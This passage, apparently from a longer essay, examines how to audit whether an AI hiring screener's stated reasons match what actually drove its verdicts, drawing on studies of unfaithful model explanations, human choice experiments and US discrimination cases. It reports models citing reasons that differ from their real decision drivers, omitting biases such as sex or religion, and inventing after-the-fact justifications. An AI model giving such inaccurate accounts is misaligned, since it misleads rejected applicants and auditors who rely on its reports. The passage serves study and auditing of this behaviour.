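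Suppose the payroll model compares A with C, the applicant who has six years' experience and no certificate, and that only A knows spreadsheets. Let the weights be 0.5 for a year of experience, 1.4 for the certificate and 0.3 for spreadsheets, all invented, with β₀ at zero. The sum is

(−2 × 0.5) + 1.4 + 0.3 = 0.7,

which gives A a 67% chance of winning, with the certificate as the main driver. A model that chose A "for the spreadsheet skills" would be naming something that did favour A but counted for much less.

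The fitted formulas predicted 80.4% of the choices on the test pairs. A rule that weighted all attributes equally predicted 69.2%, which suggests that the models gave some attributes more weight than others. But the attribute they named matched the one that most influenced their choices in only 61.0% of cases. Naming one of the four attributes at random would match in about 25%. The match rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software with little reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with more reasoning.

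The 61% figure probably makes the stated reasons look worse than they are. When the formula predicts the wrong option, the formula's main driver supports that option, but the model will normally name an attribute that supports the option it actually chose, so the two will rarely match. If all the matches came from the 80.4% of cases that the formula predicted correctly, the match rate among those cases would be 0.610 / 0.804, or about 76%.

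Some of the remaining mismatches arise because the top two attributes contributed similar amounts to the decision. In a separate analysis, Freedman and Toni identified the main driver from the option the model had chosen. The attribute the model named differed from that driver in 42.0% of the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and in 11.0% of the quarter where they were furthest apart. Random variation between runs explains less, since even the attribute a model named most often across its twelve answers to a problem matched the driver only 57% of the time.

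In a new conversation, the researchers also asked the models to score how decisive each attribute was, without asking them to choose. The top-scoring attribute matched the main driver in 61.3% of cases, so asking separately was neither better nor worse overall.

### Removing or equalising an attribute

When the fitted driver and the named attribute differ, an experiment can show which matters more. Freedman and Toni either deleted an attribute from both options or set it to medium for both, then checked whether the choice changed. They did this for three combinations of model and topic, which contained 314 such cases.

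| Change to the options | Choice changed, fitted driver | Choice changed, named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute deleted | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to medium for both | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The attribute that best fit the pattern of many decisions was a better guide to the models' choices than the attribute they named, although the named attribute often seemed to matter too. Some choices would have changed by chance anyway. The models did not name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the drug's packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

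Freedman and Toni kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute, so neither option ever dominated. Their results are therefore evidence about rationales in general, not about dominance violations. Their method would also be hard to apply to a violation such as the payroll case, because no listed attribute favours B, so there is no main driver to find. A model that offers a new criterion is in effect proposing another attribute for the list.

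### The weights behind a hiring score

Researchers at the freelance marketplace Malt estimated such weights for hiring in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers from every combination of a set of attributes and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, rated the chance of hiring from 0 to 10 and justified each rating in no more than two sentences. Because the attributes varied independently, a simple regression could estimate the average effect of each one:

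score = α + Σ βₖxₖ + ε.

The constant α is the score of a reference candidate who fits the project in every respect. Each x equals 1 if a candidate differs from the reference in a particular way, β is the resulting change in score, and ε is the part of the score the formula doesn't explain.

| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
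| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distantly related skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 |
| Closely related skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| More experience than required | +0.07 |

The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. It has no penalty for overqualification, so a model with these weights would not give A a lower score for an extra year.

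The model penalised freelancers who charged less than the client had budgeted. In one justification, it wrote that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", which agrees with the fitted weight. A client who wanted the cheapest qualified developer would consider the same result a dominance violation. The researchers quote only a few justifications and do not compare them systematically with the weights, so we can't tell how often the two agree.

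The model also penalised a lack of experience more heavily when the client was a large company than when it was a small one. The size of an office could therefore plausibly affect how a model judges applicants. But a smaller penalty for missing experience does not mean that the model prefers the less experienced applicant.

### How much a stated reason is worth

This evidence may mean that stated reasons are imperfect but informative. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each character had random weights for five attributes, which the models never saw and could not guess from common sense. In new conversations, the models then reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from their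 choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised both correlations to about 0.75. It also improved their reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled.

The prediction test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* puts a figure on how much an explanation helps. If a is the predicting model's accuracy without the explanation and b its accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

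(b − a) / (1 − a),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For 18 models judging matters such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would leave, the gain was between 11% and 37%.

The other reading is that models' stated reasons are too loosely tied to their choices to explain them. In the same study, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

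In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex.

It is also unclear whether a model has special insight into its own decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' own explanations gave normalised gains of 30% to 36%, averaged within each family of models. Explanations of the same answers by models from other families gave 28% to 33%, so most of the benefit came from reasoning that an outsider could supply. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their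 own behaviour and each other's, and found that neither was better at predicting itself.

I think the first reading is right about averages and the second is right about individual cases. A stated reason is a reasonable first guess at what influenced the model's decision, and an auditor should test it before testing other explanations. But a rejected applicant receives a single explanation, and a moderate correlation across thousands of choices gives little assurance that this one is accurate.

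### The fitted model is also an approximation

The fitted formula may be wrong, rather than the model's explanation. Freedman and Toni accept that their formula is a reconstruction, not a description of what happens inside the model. It adds together the separate effects of each attribute, but safety might affect a model's decisions only when efficacy is high.

They tested this by fitting two more flexible formulas, one of which could treat each combination of differences separately. The three formulas agreed on the most influential attribute in 92% to 96% of cases, and that attribute matched the named one 60% to 61% of the time under each formula. The choice of formula therefore explains little of the gap, at least for these simple options. The Malt researchers also treat their regression as descriptive. A more flexible method raised the share of variation explained only from 90% to 93%.

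Real files are harder to study because someone must decide how to measure each factor. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated actual responses. The match was close to zero when the researchers measured those qualities by features designed into the text, but positive when they used other participants' perceptions. So an apparent gap between reasons and choices can come from measuring the reason poorly.

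Accept-or-reject verdicts also provide little information about how much weight a model gives each qualification. Roy and colleagues tested whether required qualifications differed in their effects. They found differences in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model when the models gave scores, but in only 15 when the models accepted or rejected applicants. An auditor who can rerun the screening should therefore ask for scores as well as verdicts.

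How a model scores applicants separately may not show how it compares them side by side. When Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked three freelancers together, skills became by far the most important factor and the weight on experience fell sharply. To find out why applicant A lost, an auditor has to test the original screening prompt rather than the follow-up.

### Four questions about a new criterion

Suppose the payroll model defends its verdicts with an after-the-fact criterion, that B "suits a small office better". An auditor can put four questions to it:

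1. Is it true of the two files?
2. Did it appear in earlier rationales?
3. Does it predict verdicts across the other applicants?
4. Does changing it alone change the verdict?

The first two need only the stored files and rationales. The third needs the verdicts on other applicants, and the fourth needs access to the screening model. The numbers in the example below are invented.

**The two files.** B spent three years at a firm of 12 people, while A spent four years at a firm of 300. Only B has worked in a small office, so the criterion is true in that sense, but the files can't show whether B would do better in one. If A had also worked at a small firm, the criterion would fail this check, as an altered fact would. For the remaining questions, the auditor needs a definition that applies to every file, such as at least a year with an employer of fewer than 20 people.

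The model has screened 200 other people for the post, 80 of whom have small-office experience. Three of its rationales give the employer's size as a reason. This is some evidence that the model doesn't use employer size as a criterion, but it is not decisive, because short rationales leave things out. The auditor should count only rationales that use the employer's size to justify the verdict, not those that repeat it from the file.

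*Biases in the Blind Spot* makes the same distinction and shows why an auditor can't rule out a bias just because the model doesn't mention it. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that was identical except for the applicant's stated religious affiliation. It called the debt an insurmountable concern when it rejected the first application, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same level of debt when it approved the second. Neither explanation mentioned religion, so an auditor has to look at the decisions themselves.

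**Other applicants.** The next table shows how many of the 200 the model accepted.

| | Small-office experience | No small-office experience |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll certificate | 34 of 50 (68%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| No certificate | 6 of 30 (20%) | 17 of 80 (21%) |
| All applicants | 40 of 80 (50%) | 45 of 120 (38%) |

Among applicants with the same certificate status, small-office experience makes almost no difference to whether the model accepts them. The overall rates in the bottom row, half of those with small-office experience and 38% of the rest, seem to support the model's explanation only because more of the first group have certificates.

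The normalised gain gives the same answer. Someone who predicts that the model accepts everyone with a certificate and rejects everyone else is right about 149 of the 200, or 74.5%. Knowing about small-office experience would not change any of these predictions, so the gain is

(0.745 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.

The table also shows that the model usually favours the certificate that A has and B lacks, which makes its rejection of A harder to explain.

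The auditor now edits A's file so that the employer has 12 staff instead of 300, changes nothing else, and runs the original screening prompt 100 times on each version. The model accepts the original in 58 runs and the edited file in 60. If the criterion had decided the verdict, the edit should have raised A's chances substantially. Karvonen and colleagues found a clear effect when they renamed two misleading parameters in a short piece of code. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the original code in 26 of 30 answers and the renamed version in only one of 30.

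With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error on the two-point difference is about 14 points, so a modest effect could escape notice. Testing other applicants' files as well shows whether an effect extends beyond A. *Biases in the Blind Spot* compares two versions of each file and counts the cases in which the verdicts differ. Suppose the auditor makes a small-office and a large-office version of all 200 files. The model accepts only the small-office version of 14 and only the large-office version of 11. The usual test statistic for paired verdicts is

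(14 − 11)² / (14 + 11) = 0.36,

far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The estimated effect is 3/200, or 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5. That still leaves room for effects as large as the 3 to 5 points that the study found for sex and race in hiring, using more than 1,300 résumés. But an effect of that size would seldom decide a particular verdict.

The small-office criterion is therefore true of the files, but the other three checks provide no evidence that it produced the verdicts. This does not show that "insufficient payroll depth" produced them instead, since that reason would have to pass the same checks.

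Changing one thing at a time can also miss a criterion that matters only in combination with something else. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* identifies this weakness in earlier research. For example, small-office experience might help only applicants who have no certificate. The auditor can check this by editing B's file too, and by looking separately at applicants with and without certificates. If the model had said only that B was "a better overall fit", the auditor would have nothing definite to edit and would first have to ask what in B's file made B a better fit.

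## How people and courts treat inconsistent choices

People also make inconsistent choices, and researchers have pointed out the inconsistencies to them to see how they respond. Courts face a related problem when a lawyer or employer treats two similar people differently and gives a reason that seems to apply to both. We can't use this evidence to predict what a model will do, but it helps us judge when a change of mind or a new reason reveals something about the original decision.

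### Showing people that they broke a rule

In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage, an American statistician, to choose between some lotteries. Savage's answers broke the sure-thing principle, a rule of his own theory of rational choice. According to the principle, if two lotteries pay the same amount whenever a ticket numbered 26 to 100 comes up, those tickets should not affect which lottery you prefer. Savage thought again, changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error."

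Other people were harder to persuade. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave 29 people choices of the same kind, showed them an argument for the opposite answer and asked them to choose again. Breaking the rule was still the most common pattern. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) cites a later version with real payments that had the same result.

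Of the 147 participants in that version, 60 had first broken the rule, and 32 of them followed it after reading an argument for it. The other 87 had first followed the rule, and 33 of them broke it after reading an argument against it. The number of people breaking the rule therefore only changed from 60 to 61. If the researchers had shown arguments only to the rule-breakers, they would have seen 53% of them switch and could easily have concluded that the rule itself was convincing. An auditor who asks the follow-up only about dominance violations could make the same mistake.

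Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid suggesting arguments to participants. They first asked 110 people, mostly students, which of several rules they wanted to apply to their choices. Picking a rule meant giving up some control, because the rule might then determine a paid choice. Participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had selected to provoke violations of the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and their choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

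The list of rules included six standard ones and the reverse of each, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Participants picked the standard rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to whatever the experimenter offered. But people who had picked a standard rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't (30% against 24%, a difference that could be due to chance). A model's claim that it always prefers the better-qualified applicant may predict its verdicts just as poorly.

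### Revisions when the rule is dominance

One of the six rules was first-order stochastic dominance, which is the version of dominance that applies to lotteries. Lottery p dominates lottery q if, for every amount x,

P(p pays more than x) ≥ P(q pays more than x),

with a strict inequality for at least one x. This was the most popular rule, picked by 90% of participants, and 85% of those who picked it then broke it at least once. The table shows what people did when they saw the conflict.

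| Rule they had picked and broken | Conflicts | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Reversed dominance | 16 | 44% | 19% | 38% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude from the 47% in the first row that people often regard their violations as mistakes. Dominance lowers this average. For the other five rules together, people changed their choices in about 59% of conflicts, twice the rate for dominance.

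The last row covers the few people who had picked the absurd rule that one should take the worse lottery. In 7 of 16 conflicts, they changed their choices to obey it. Sixteen cases are too few to support much, but they suggest that some people revise their choices out of a general wish to look consistent. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule, accounting for each person having contributed several conflicts. They found that people revised in favour of the standard rule more than its reverse for only two of the six rules, neither of which was dominance.

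People who leave a conflict unresolved don't always stand by it. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that some participants didn't want to make the effort. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay a dollar to choose without a rule, and so faced more conflicts, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last. Another explanation, from Bayle and colleagues, is that dominance between lotteries is hard to see even when someone points it out.

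An example from Herweg and colleagues shows how hard. The columns give the probability of each outcome.

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries pay €30 with probability 20%. The first pays €9 with probability 42% and the second with probability 18% + 20% = 38%, so the first dominates. Yet 42% of the 90 people in an earlier experiment, which had smaller prizes, chose the second. They may have missed the arithmetic, or they may have looked at the last column and imagined their regret at winning nothing when the other lottery would have paid the top prize. The definition of dominance leaves out such regret, much as a list of job requirements leaves out things an employer may care about.

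Herweg and colleagues revised Nielsen and Rehbeck's design to test such reasons more fairly. They dropped the reversed rules, which may have made the standard ones look good by contrast. They also had their 237 participants review all their choices, including, as a placebo, those that broke no rule. They found that 52% of participants broke dominance at least once. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and obeying the rule, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. For dominance, mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common. Across all four rules they tested, about 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional.

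These results set a modest standard for models, because people who see that they have violated dominance often leave their choices unchanged. Those who do revise may be persuaded by the rule or embarrassed by the inconsistency. The payroll case should be easier than the lotteries, though, because nobody has to add up probabilities to see that four years and a certificate beat three years without one.

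### Options judged alone and together

People tend to respect dominance when they see both options and the dominance is easy to see. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked students how much they would pay for various goods. Some saw only the better option, some saw only the worse one, and some saw both. In one experiment, the better option was 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, and the worse was 7 ounces overflowing a 5-ounce cup. In another, the better option was a dinner set with 31 intact pieces and 9 broken ones, and the worse was a set with just 24 of the same intact pieces.

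| | Better option, seen alone | Worse option, seen alone | Better option, seen together | Worse option, seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Dinner set | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a generous serving, but anyone can see that a cup is underfilled. So people judge a serving by how well it fills its cup until they can compare it with a second serving. He adds that the effect should be weaker for people who know the trade, such as ice cream sellers.

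The reversals in the two rows of the table came about differently. Seeing both options mostly lowered the price people put on the worse ice cream, by 70 cents, but mostly raised the price they put on the better dinner set, by almost $9. An inconsistent screener can likewise conclude that it was too generous to B or too hard on A.

Hsee had earlier found a similar pattern with job candidates. People assessed programmers for a job that used a language called KY. When they saw one candidate at a time, they offered more to a candidate with 10 KY programs and a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 than to one with 70 programs and an average of 2.5. Neither candidate was better on both measures, but the example shows how grades on a familiar scale can outweigh relevant experience when the reader doesn't know how much experience is normal. In the same way, A's fourth year of payroll work could count for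 little while a minor flaw in A's file stood out.

List (2002) studied the effect with baseball cards in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*. According to *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, people tended to value ten good cards more than ten good cards plus three poorer ones when they judged each package separately, but valued the larger package more when they saw both.

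The separate-judgment result has held up better than the reversal. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, call their repeat of Hsee's experiments mostly successful. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference summary of that work, reports that the preference for the worse option seen alone was smaller among the repeat's 403 participants than in Hsee's experiments. It fell from 0.74 to 0.32 standard deviations for the ice cream and from 0.97 to 0.76 for the dinner set. Surprisingly, the evidence was weaker that people prefer the better option when they see both, though most people would expect that result.

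Hsee notes that participants who valued the worse option more highly in separate evaluation did not strictly violate dominance, because they never knew about the other option. Similarly, a screening model's dominance violation does not necessarily mean that it ever preferred B to A.

In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes many of these reversals to qualities that people can't assess in isolation. He also asks whether either method, judging options side by side or judging them alone, is reliable. Hsee argues that the better method depends on the purpose. Judging side by side is better for finding the objectively superior option, but judging an option alone may better predict how people will experience it, since they will rarely have the alternative in front of them. An employer choosing a payroll clerk mostly wants to find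 the superior applicant, but a side-by-side comparison can lead the employer to give a certificate too much weight simply because the other applicant lacks one.

### Criteria that follow the favoured candidate

People who compare candidates side by side can still defend a biased choice by changing which qualification they treat as most important. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, asked male students to choose a manager for a construction company. One finalist had more education and the other had more experience. About three quarters of the students chose the better-educated candidate when the files did not reveal the candidates' sex, and about as many did when that candidate was a man competing against a woman. Only 43% chose the better-educated candidate when she was the woman.

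The students' reasons changed along with their choices. The share who named education as the most important criterion fell from about half to about a fifth when the woman was the more educated applicant. No single answer looks suspicious, because experience is a good reason to hire a construction manager. The bias shows only when we compare groups of students who saw the same qualifications assigned to different applicants.

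Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, found the same behaviour when people assessed applicants for police chief. The applicant was a man or a woman and was either streetwise or well educated. Participants recognised the applicant's strengths regardless of gender, but they adjusted the standard, treating whichever credentials the male applicant had as the ones the job required. For a post as a professor of women's studies, the adjustment favoured women. The models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested did something similar when they switched arguments between two versions of a geography question.

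Uhlmann and Cohen then had some participants commit to the hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared. This is good evidence that the flexible criteria helped produce the biased decisions. If participants had only used the criteria to justify choices they had already made, committing to them in advance would not have changed those choices.

An employer using a model can do the same by writing down the criteria, and roughly how much each one counts, before any file arrives. The payroll advertisement does part of this by setting a two-year minimum and stating a preference for a certificate. If the model's later explanation is that B suits a small office, the auditor can see at once that this was not one of the employer's criteria.

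This remedy will probably help less with a model than with Uhlmann and Cohen's participants, who remembered the criteria they had committed to and presumably felt bound by them. A model that screens each applicant in a separate call has no such memory, so the employer must put the criteria into every prompt. Even then, the model may apply them unevenly, as Liao and colleagues' models did with their content rules. The model can also decide what a vague criterion such as "depth of payroll experience" means after reading the file. "At least two years of payroll work" leaves much less room for this.

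Neither experiment involved a dominated candidate. Participants faced a real trade-off between education and experience, and they could justify their choice by giving more weight to one of the two. To justify choosing B over A, a person would have to find an advantage for B that the files don't obviously contain.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

People can find such advantages quickly. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the choice-blindness experiment that Wu adapted for models and for people who label training data. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants detected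 only about a quarter of the swaps, even on a generous count. Some justified their supposed choice by features only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

The usual interpretation is that participants were wrong about what they had chosen and made up reasons for it. In *Is Choice Blindness a Case of Self-Ignorance?*, Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2021) argue instead that the participant's choice may have changed when the second photograph appeared. If so, someone who says "I like her earrings" is correctly reporting what they now prefer and why, and their only error is failing to notice that they used to prefer the other face.

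A later experiment gives this reply some support. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson and colleagues (2014) let participants choose again between the same faces and found that they tended to favour the one they had been led to believe they had picked. Their preferences had therefore changed by the second choice, though the change could have come from giving reasons rather than before they gave them.

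Whichever reading is right, the earrings can't explain the first choice. The reply helps an auditor distinguish how a model weighs the two files in the follow-up from why it originally accepted B and rejected A. A new reason for preferring B may accurately describe the model's current assessment but be false as an explanation of the original decision. An employer deciding whom to interview wants the current assessment, while a rejected applicant who asks for the reason wants to know why they were rejected.

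### Paired cases in US courts

When American courts must decide whether a stated reason was the real one, they cannot run experiments and rely heavily on comparing cases. Much of the law comes from jury selection. Each side may remove some prospective jurors without explanation, but since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), prosecutors may not do so because of race. If the defence makes a plausible accusation, the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason and the judge must decide whether to believe it.

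In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), Texas prosecutors had removed 10 of the 11 black jury panel members who were still eligible. The Supreme Court compared them with white panel members whom the prosecutors had accepted. It held that there is evidence of deliberate discrimination when the reason for removing a black panel member applies just as well to an otherwise similar person of another race who was allowed to serve. The Court added that the two people don't have to match in every respect, because no two jurors are identical and requiring an exact match would make the rule useless.

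The prosecutor said that Billy Jean Fields, one of the ten, would not vote for a death sentence if the defendant could be rehabilitated. But Fields had firmly supported the death penalty, and the prosecutors had accepted white jurors with more serious doubts about it. When the defence pointed out the mistake, the prosecutor brought up a criminal conviction of Fields's brother. The Court said that this new explanation "reeks of afterthought".

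The Court also barred judges from replacing a prosecutor's failed reason with a better one of their own. They must assess the reasons he actually gave. Auditors face the same temptation, because someone who knows the payroll trade could probably make a reasonable case for B that played no part in the model's decision.

In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the Supreme Court compared prosecutors' stated reasons for removing jurors with the prosecution's own file. Georgia prosecutors had removed all four eligible black jurors from a murder trial in 1987. They said that Marilyn Garrett, who was 34, was too close in age to the 19-year-old defendant, but they did not remove eight white panel members under 36. Their reasons for removing Eric Hood, another black juror, shifted from his son's age to his church. The prosecutor told the trial court that removing Garrett was a last-minute decision, but when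 the defence obtained the file years later, it showed that somebody had highlighted the names of the black panel members and put Garrett on a list of "definite NO's". The Supreme Court concluded that race had substantially motivated both removals.

These decisions are narrower than they may seem. In *Miller-El*, the comparisons were one part of the evidence, which also included differences in how prosecutors questioned black and white panel members and the county's history of excluding black jurors. In *Foster*, the file was so damaging that it is hard to tell from the case how the Court would have ruled on the comparisons and the shifting reasons alone.

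*Ash v. Tyson Foods* (2006) is closer to the payroll case because it concerned promotions. Two black superintendents at a poultry plant in Alabama argued that they were better qualified than the two white men promoted instead. The appeals court had ruled that superior qualifications could show the employer's stated reason was false only if the gap was so wide that it virtually "jumped off the page". The Supreme Court rejected this test as unhelpful and imprecise, but it did not say how wide the gap must be and sent the case back.

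Dominance does not settle that question, because courts consider how much stronger one applicant is, not only which one is stronger, and employers have some freedom to choose between closely matched people. An advantage of one certificate and one year might not be enough. An employer that passed over A for B could therefore still win in court, even though its choice was inconsistent with its own advertisement.

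### From a false reason to a motive

Courts use these comparisons to infer motive. Under *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), an age discrimination case, a jury that finds an employer's explanation false may conclude that the employer is covering up discrimination, partly because the employer is in the best position to know its real reason. An employer that knows its real reason and gives a different one is probably hiding something. The jury doesn't have to draw this conclusion, and an honest mistake or an embarrassing but lawful reason can defeat it.

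This argument doesn't fit a language model, which may have no better access than an outsider to why it rejected A. A false reason from a model is therefore much weaker evidence of concealment than the same reason from a prosecutor. The model's false reason also doesn't show that the employer lied, since the employer may have passed it on in good faith.

Shifting reasons are also weaker evidence of pretext in the model's case. The prosecutor who struck Fields from the jury knew about Fields's brother from the start and could have mentioned him. The payroll model first judged A and B separately, so any reason that depends on comparing them has to be new. That doesn't explain a newly cited fault in A's own file, which the model was given the first time.

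The comparison requires no assumption about motive or self-knowledge. "Insufficient payroll depth" fits B at least as well as A, so it can't by itself explain the different verdicts, whether a person or a model wrote it. Because A dominates B, the comparison is cleaner than any in *Miller-El*, where the Court had to ask whether the jurors were similar enough. An auditor can also change one fact in A's file and run the decision again, which a court can't do with a past jury selection.

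## What a correction, a defence and a new criterion each show

When the payroll model answers the follow-up, the auditor has two accounts of the same decisions to judge, and one can be faithful when the other isn't. The first rationale, "insufficient payroll depth", is faithful if it reported what led the model to reject A. The follow-up answer is faithful if it reports what produced the model's present view, but it can still be wrong about the original decision. For example, a model that misread A's four years as four months could have written a faithful first rationale and then, when pressed, invented a concern about the size of the office.

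No published study appears to have taken a real dominance violation, shown the model both files and both verdicts, and asked it to account for them. Roy and colleagues come closest in hiring. They had models judge the same ordered résumés separately and in pairs, but didn't ask them to explain any disagreement between the two sets of judgments. Hao and colleagues asked models to explain an omission with a known cause, but not in hiring. Interpreting each answer therefore depends on related experiments like these and on argument.

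### What the model has to go on

If the auditor opens a fresh session and pastes in the two files and verdicts, the model has the same evidence as any outside reader. Its explanation may be correct, but it is a new inference from that evidence, and another company's model could have written it.

Continuing the original conversation changes this a little, because the model can then draw on the internal states it computed for the earlier text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this on Claude Opus 4.1 and other models. The researchers showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced it to answer with a random word. When they asked whether it had meant to say that word, it usually called the word an accident. They then repeated the test, adding an internal representation of the word to the model's activations for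 the earlier sentence. The model called the word an accident less often, and when it said it had meant the word, it made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the representation after the forced word had no similar effect, so the answer depended partly on states the model had computed before that word.

A follow-up answer in the same conversation can therefore draw on traces of the original decision and still contain an invented explanation. In the payroll case, the model judged A and B in different conversations. The auditor can continue only one of them and has to paste in the other file and verdict as new text, so the model could draw on traces of at most one of the two verdicts.

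A fresh session isn't perfectly neutral either. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B was less uncertain about each next word when it read its own responses than when it read those of four other models, even if the text was in a user's message. The effect was essentially absent in models of about two billion parameters and grew with model size. This doesn't show that a model will defend a familiar rationale, but an auditor can paraphrase the original rationales in some runs to see whether the answer changes.

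### A correction that gives no cause

The model might answer, "A has more experience and the certificate. I should have accepted A." Unless it was just yielding to the question, this shows that it can rank the pair when it sees both files. Castleman and colleagues' results suggest that most capable models can do that without being challenged. But we learn almost nothing from the answer about why the model rejected A. It could have written the same answer whether the cause was a misread date, a badly converted file, a bias against A's name or chance.

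Models can recognise a fault in their own work without being able to explain it. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that some models used clearly illogical steps to answer hard maths problems, but classified the same steps as illogical when shown them in a separate run.

The facts that a model lists in a correction may not help either. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models factual questions, gave them a document containing a wrong answer, and varied how the prompt presented the document. In 71 cases, the same model followed the document in one version and rejected it in the other. The reasoning in these opposite answers was almost as similar (0.784 on a measure of textual similarity) as the reasoning in answers that agreed (0.817), and far more similar than the reasoning for unrelated questions (0.140). For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6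 recited the same facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki when it leaned towards a document that called him a politician and when it rejected the document. GPT-4o was an exception because its reasoning did change with its answer, but this comparison rests on only 12 cases. If a model could list A's qualifications before either verdict, we can learn little about what went wrong from seeing them in the correction.

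A declared tie is similar, except that the auditor can check it against repeated runs. If the model accepts each applicant about half the time, "the decision could have gone either way" may be the most accurate explanation. That would also count against the first rationale, which attributed a nearly random rejection to a lack of depth. But if the model accepts B in 90% of runs and A in 10%, calling it a tie misdescribes the original decisions.

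### A correction that names a misreading

"I read A's four years in payroll as four months" is a more useful answer because an auditor can test it. It still needs testing, since a model that has been shown its mistake can make up an explanation for it. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), models had to reconstruct the reasoning behind a pupil's wrong answer, and a common failure was to solve the problem correctly and then add an unjustified step. One model got the right answer, 18, and then arbitrarily changed the calculation to reach 36. The follow-up question also gives the model a wrong result to explain, and a misread date is an easy explanation.

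The wording of the first rationale, "insufficient payroll depth", fits a misreading but also fits many other causes, so it neither confirms nor refutes the model's answer. "Only four months in payroll" would have put the misreading on record before anybody asked about it. If the wording had been "four years in payroll, but without sufficient depth", the model would have read the years correctly and its confession would be false.

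Roy and colleagues recommend that a screening system record the source evidence, the assessment of each qualification and the final decision separately. An entry of "certificate: absent", made at the time of the assessment, would show that the model had missed A's certificate, but the auditor would still need to establish that this affected the verdict.

Without such a record, the auditor can repair the supposed misreading and run the original screening prompt again. Rastogi (2026) tested a similar repair in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. Small open models had to pick one and say what was missing from the profile of another. About 32% of the specific complaints were about something the profile did contain. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added it in a sentence and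 asked again. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile didn't mention the director's death. The model chose that film when the profile gained a sentence about the death, but kept its original answer when the added sentence was irrelevant and of similar length.

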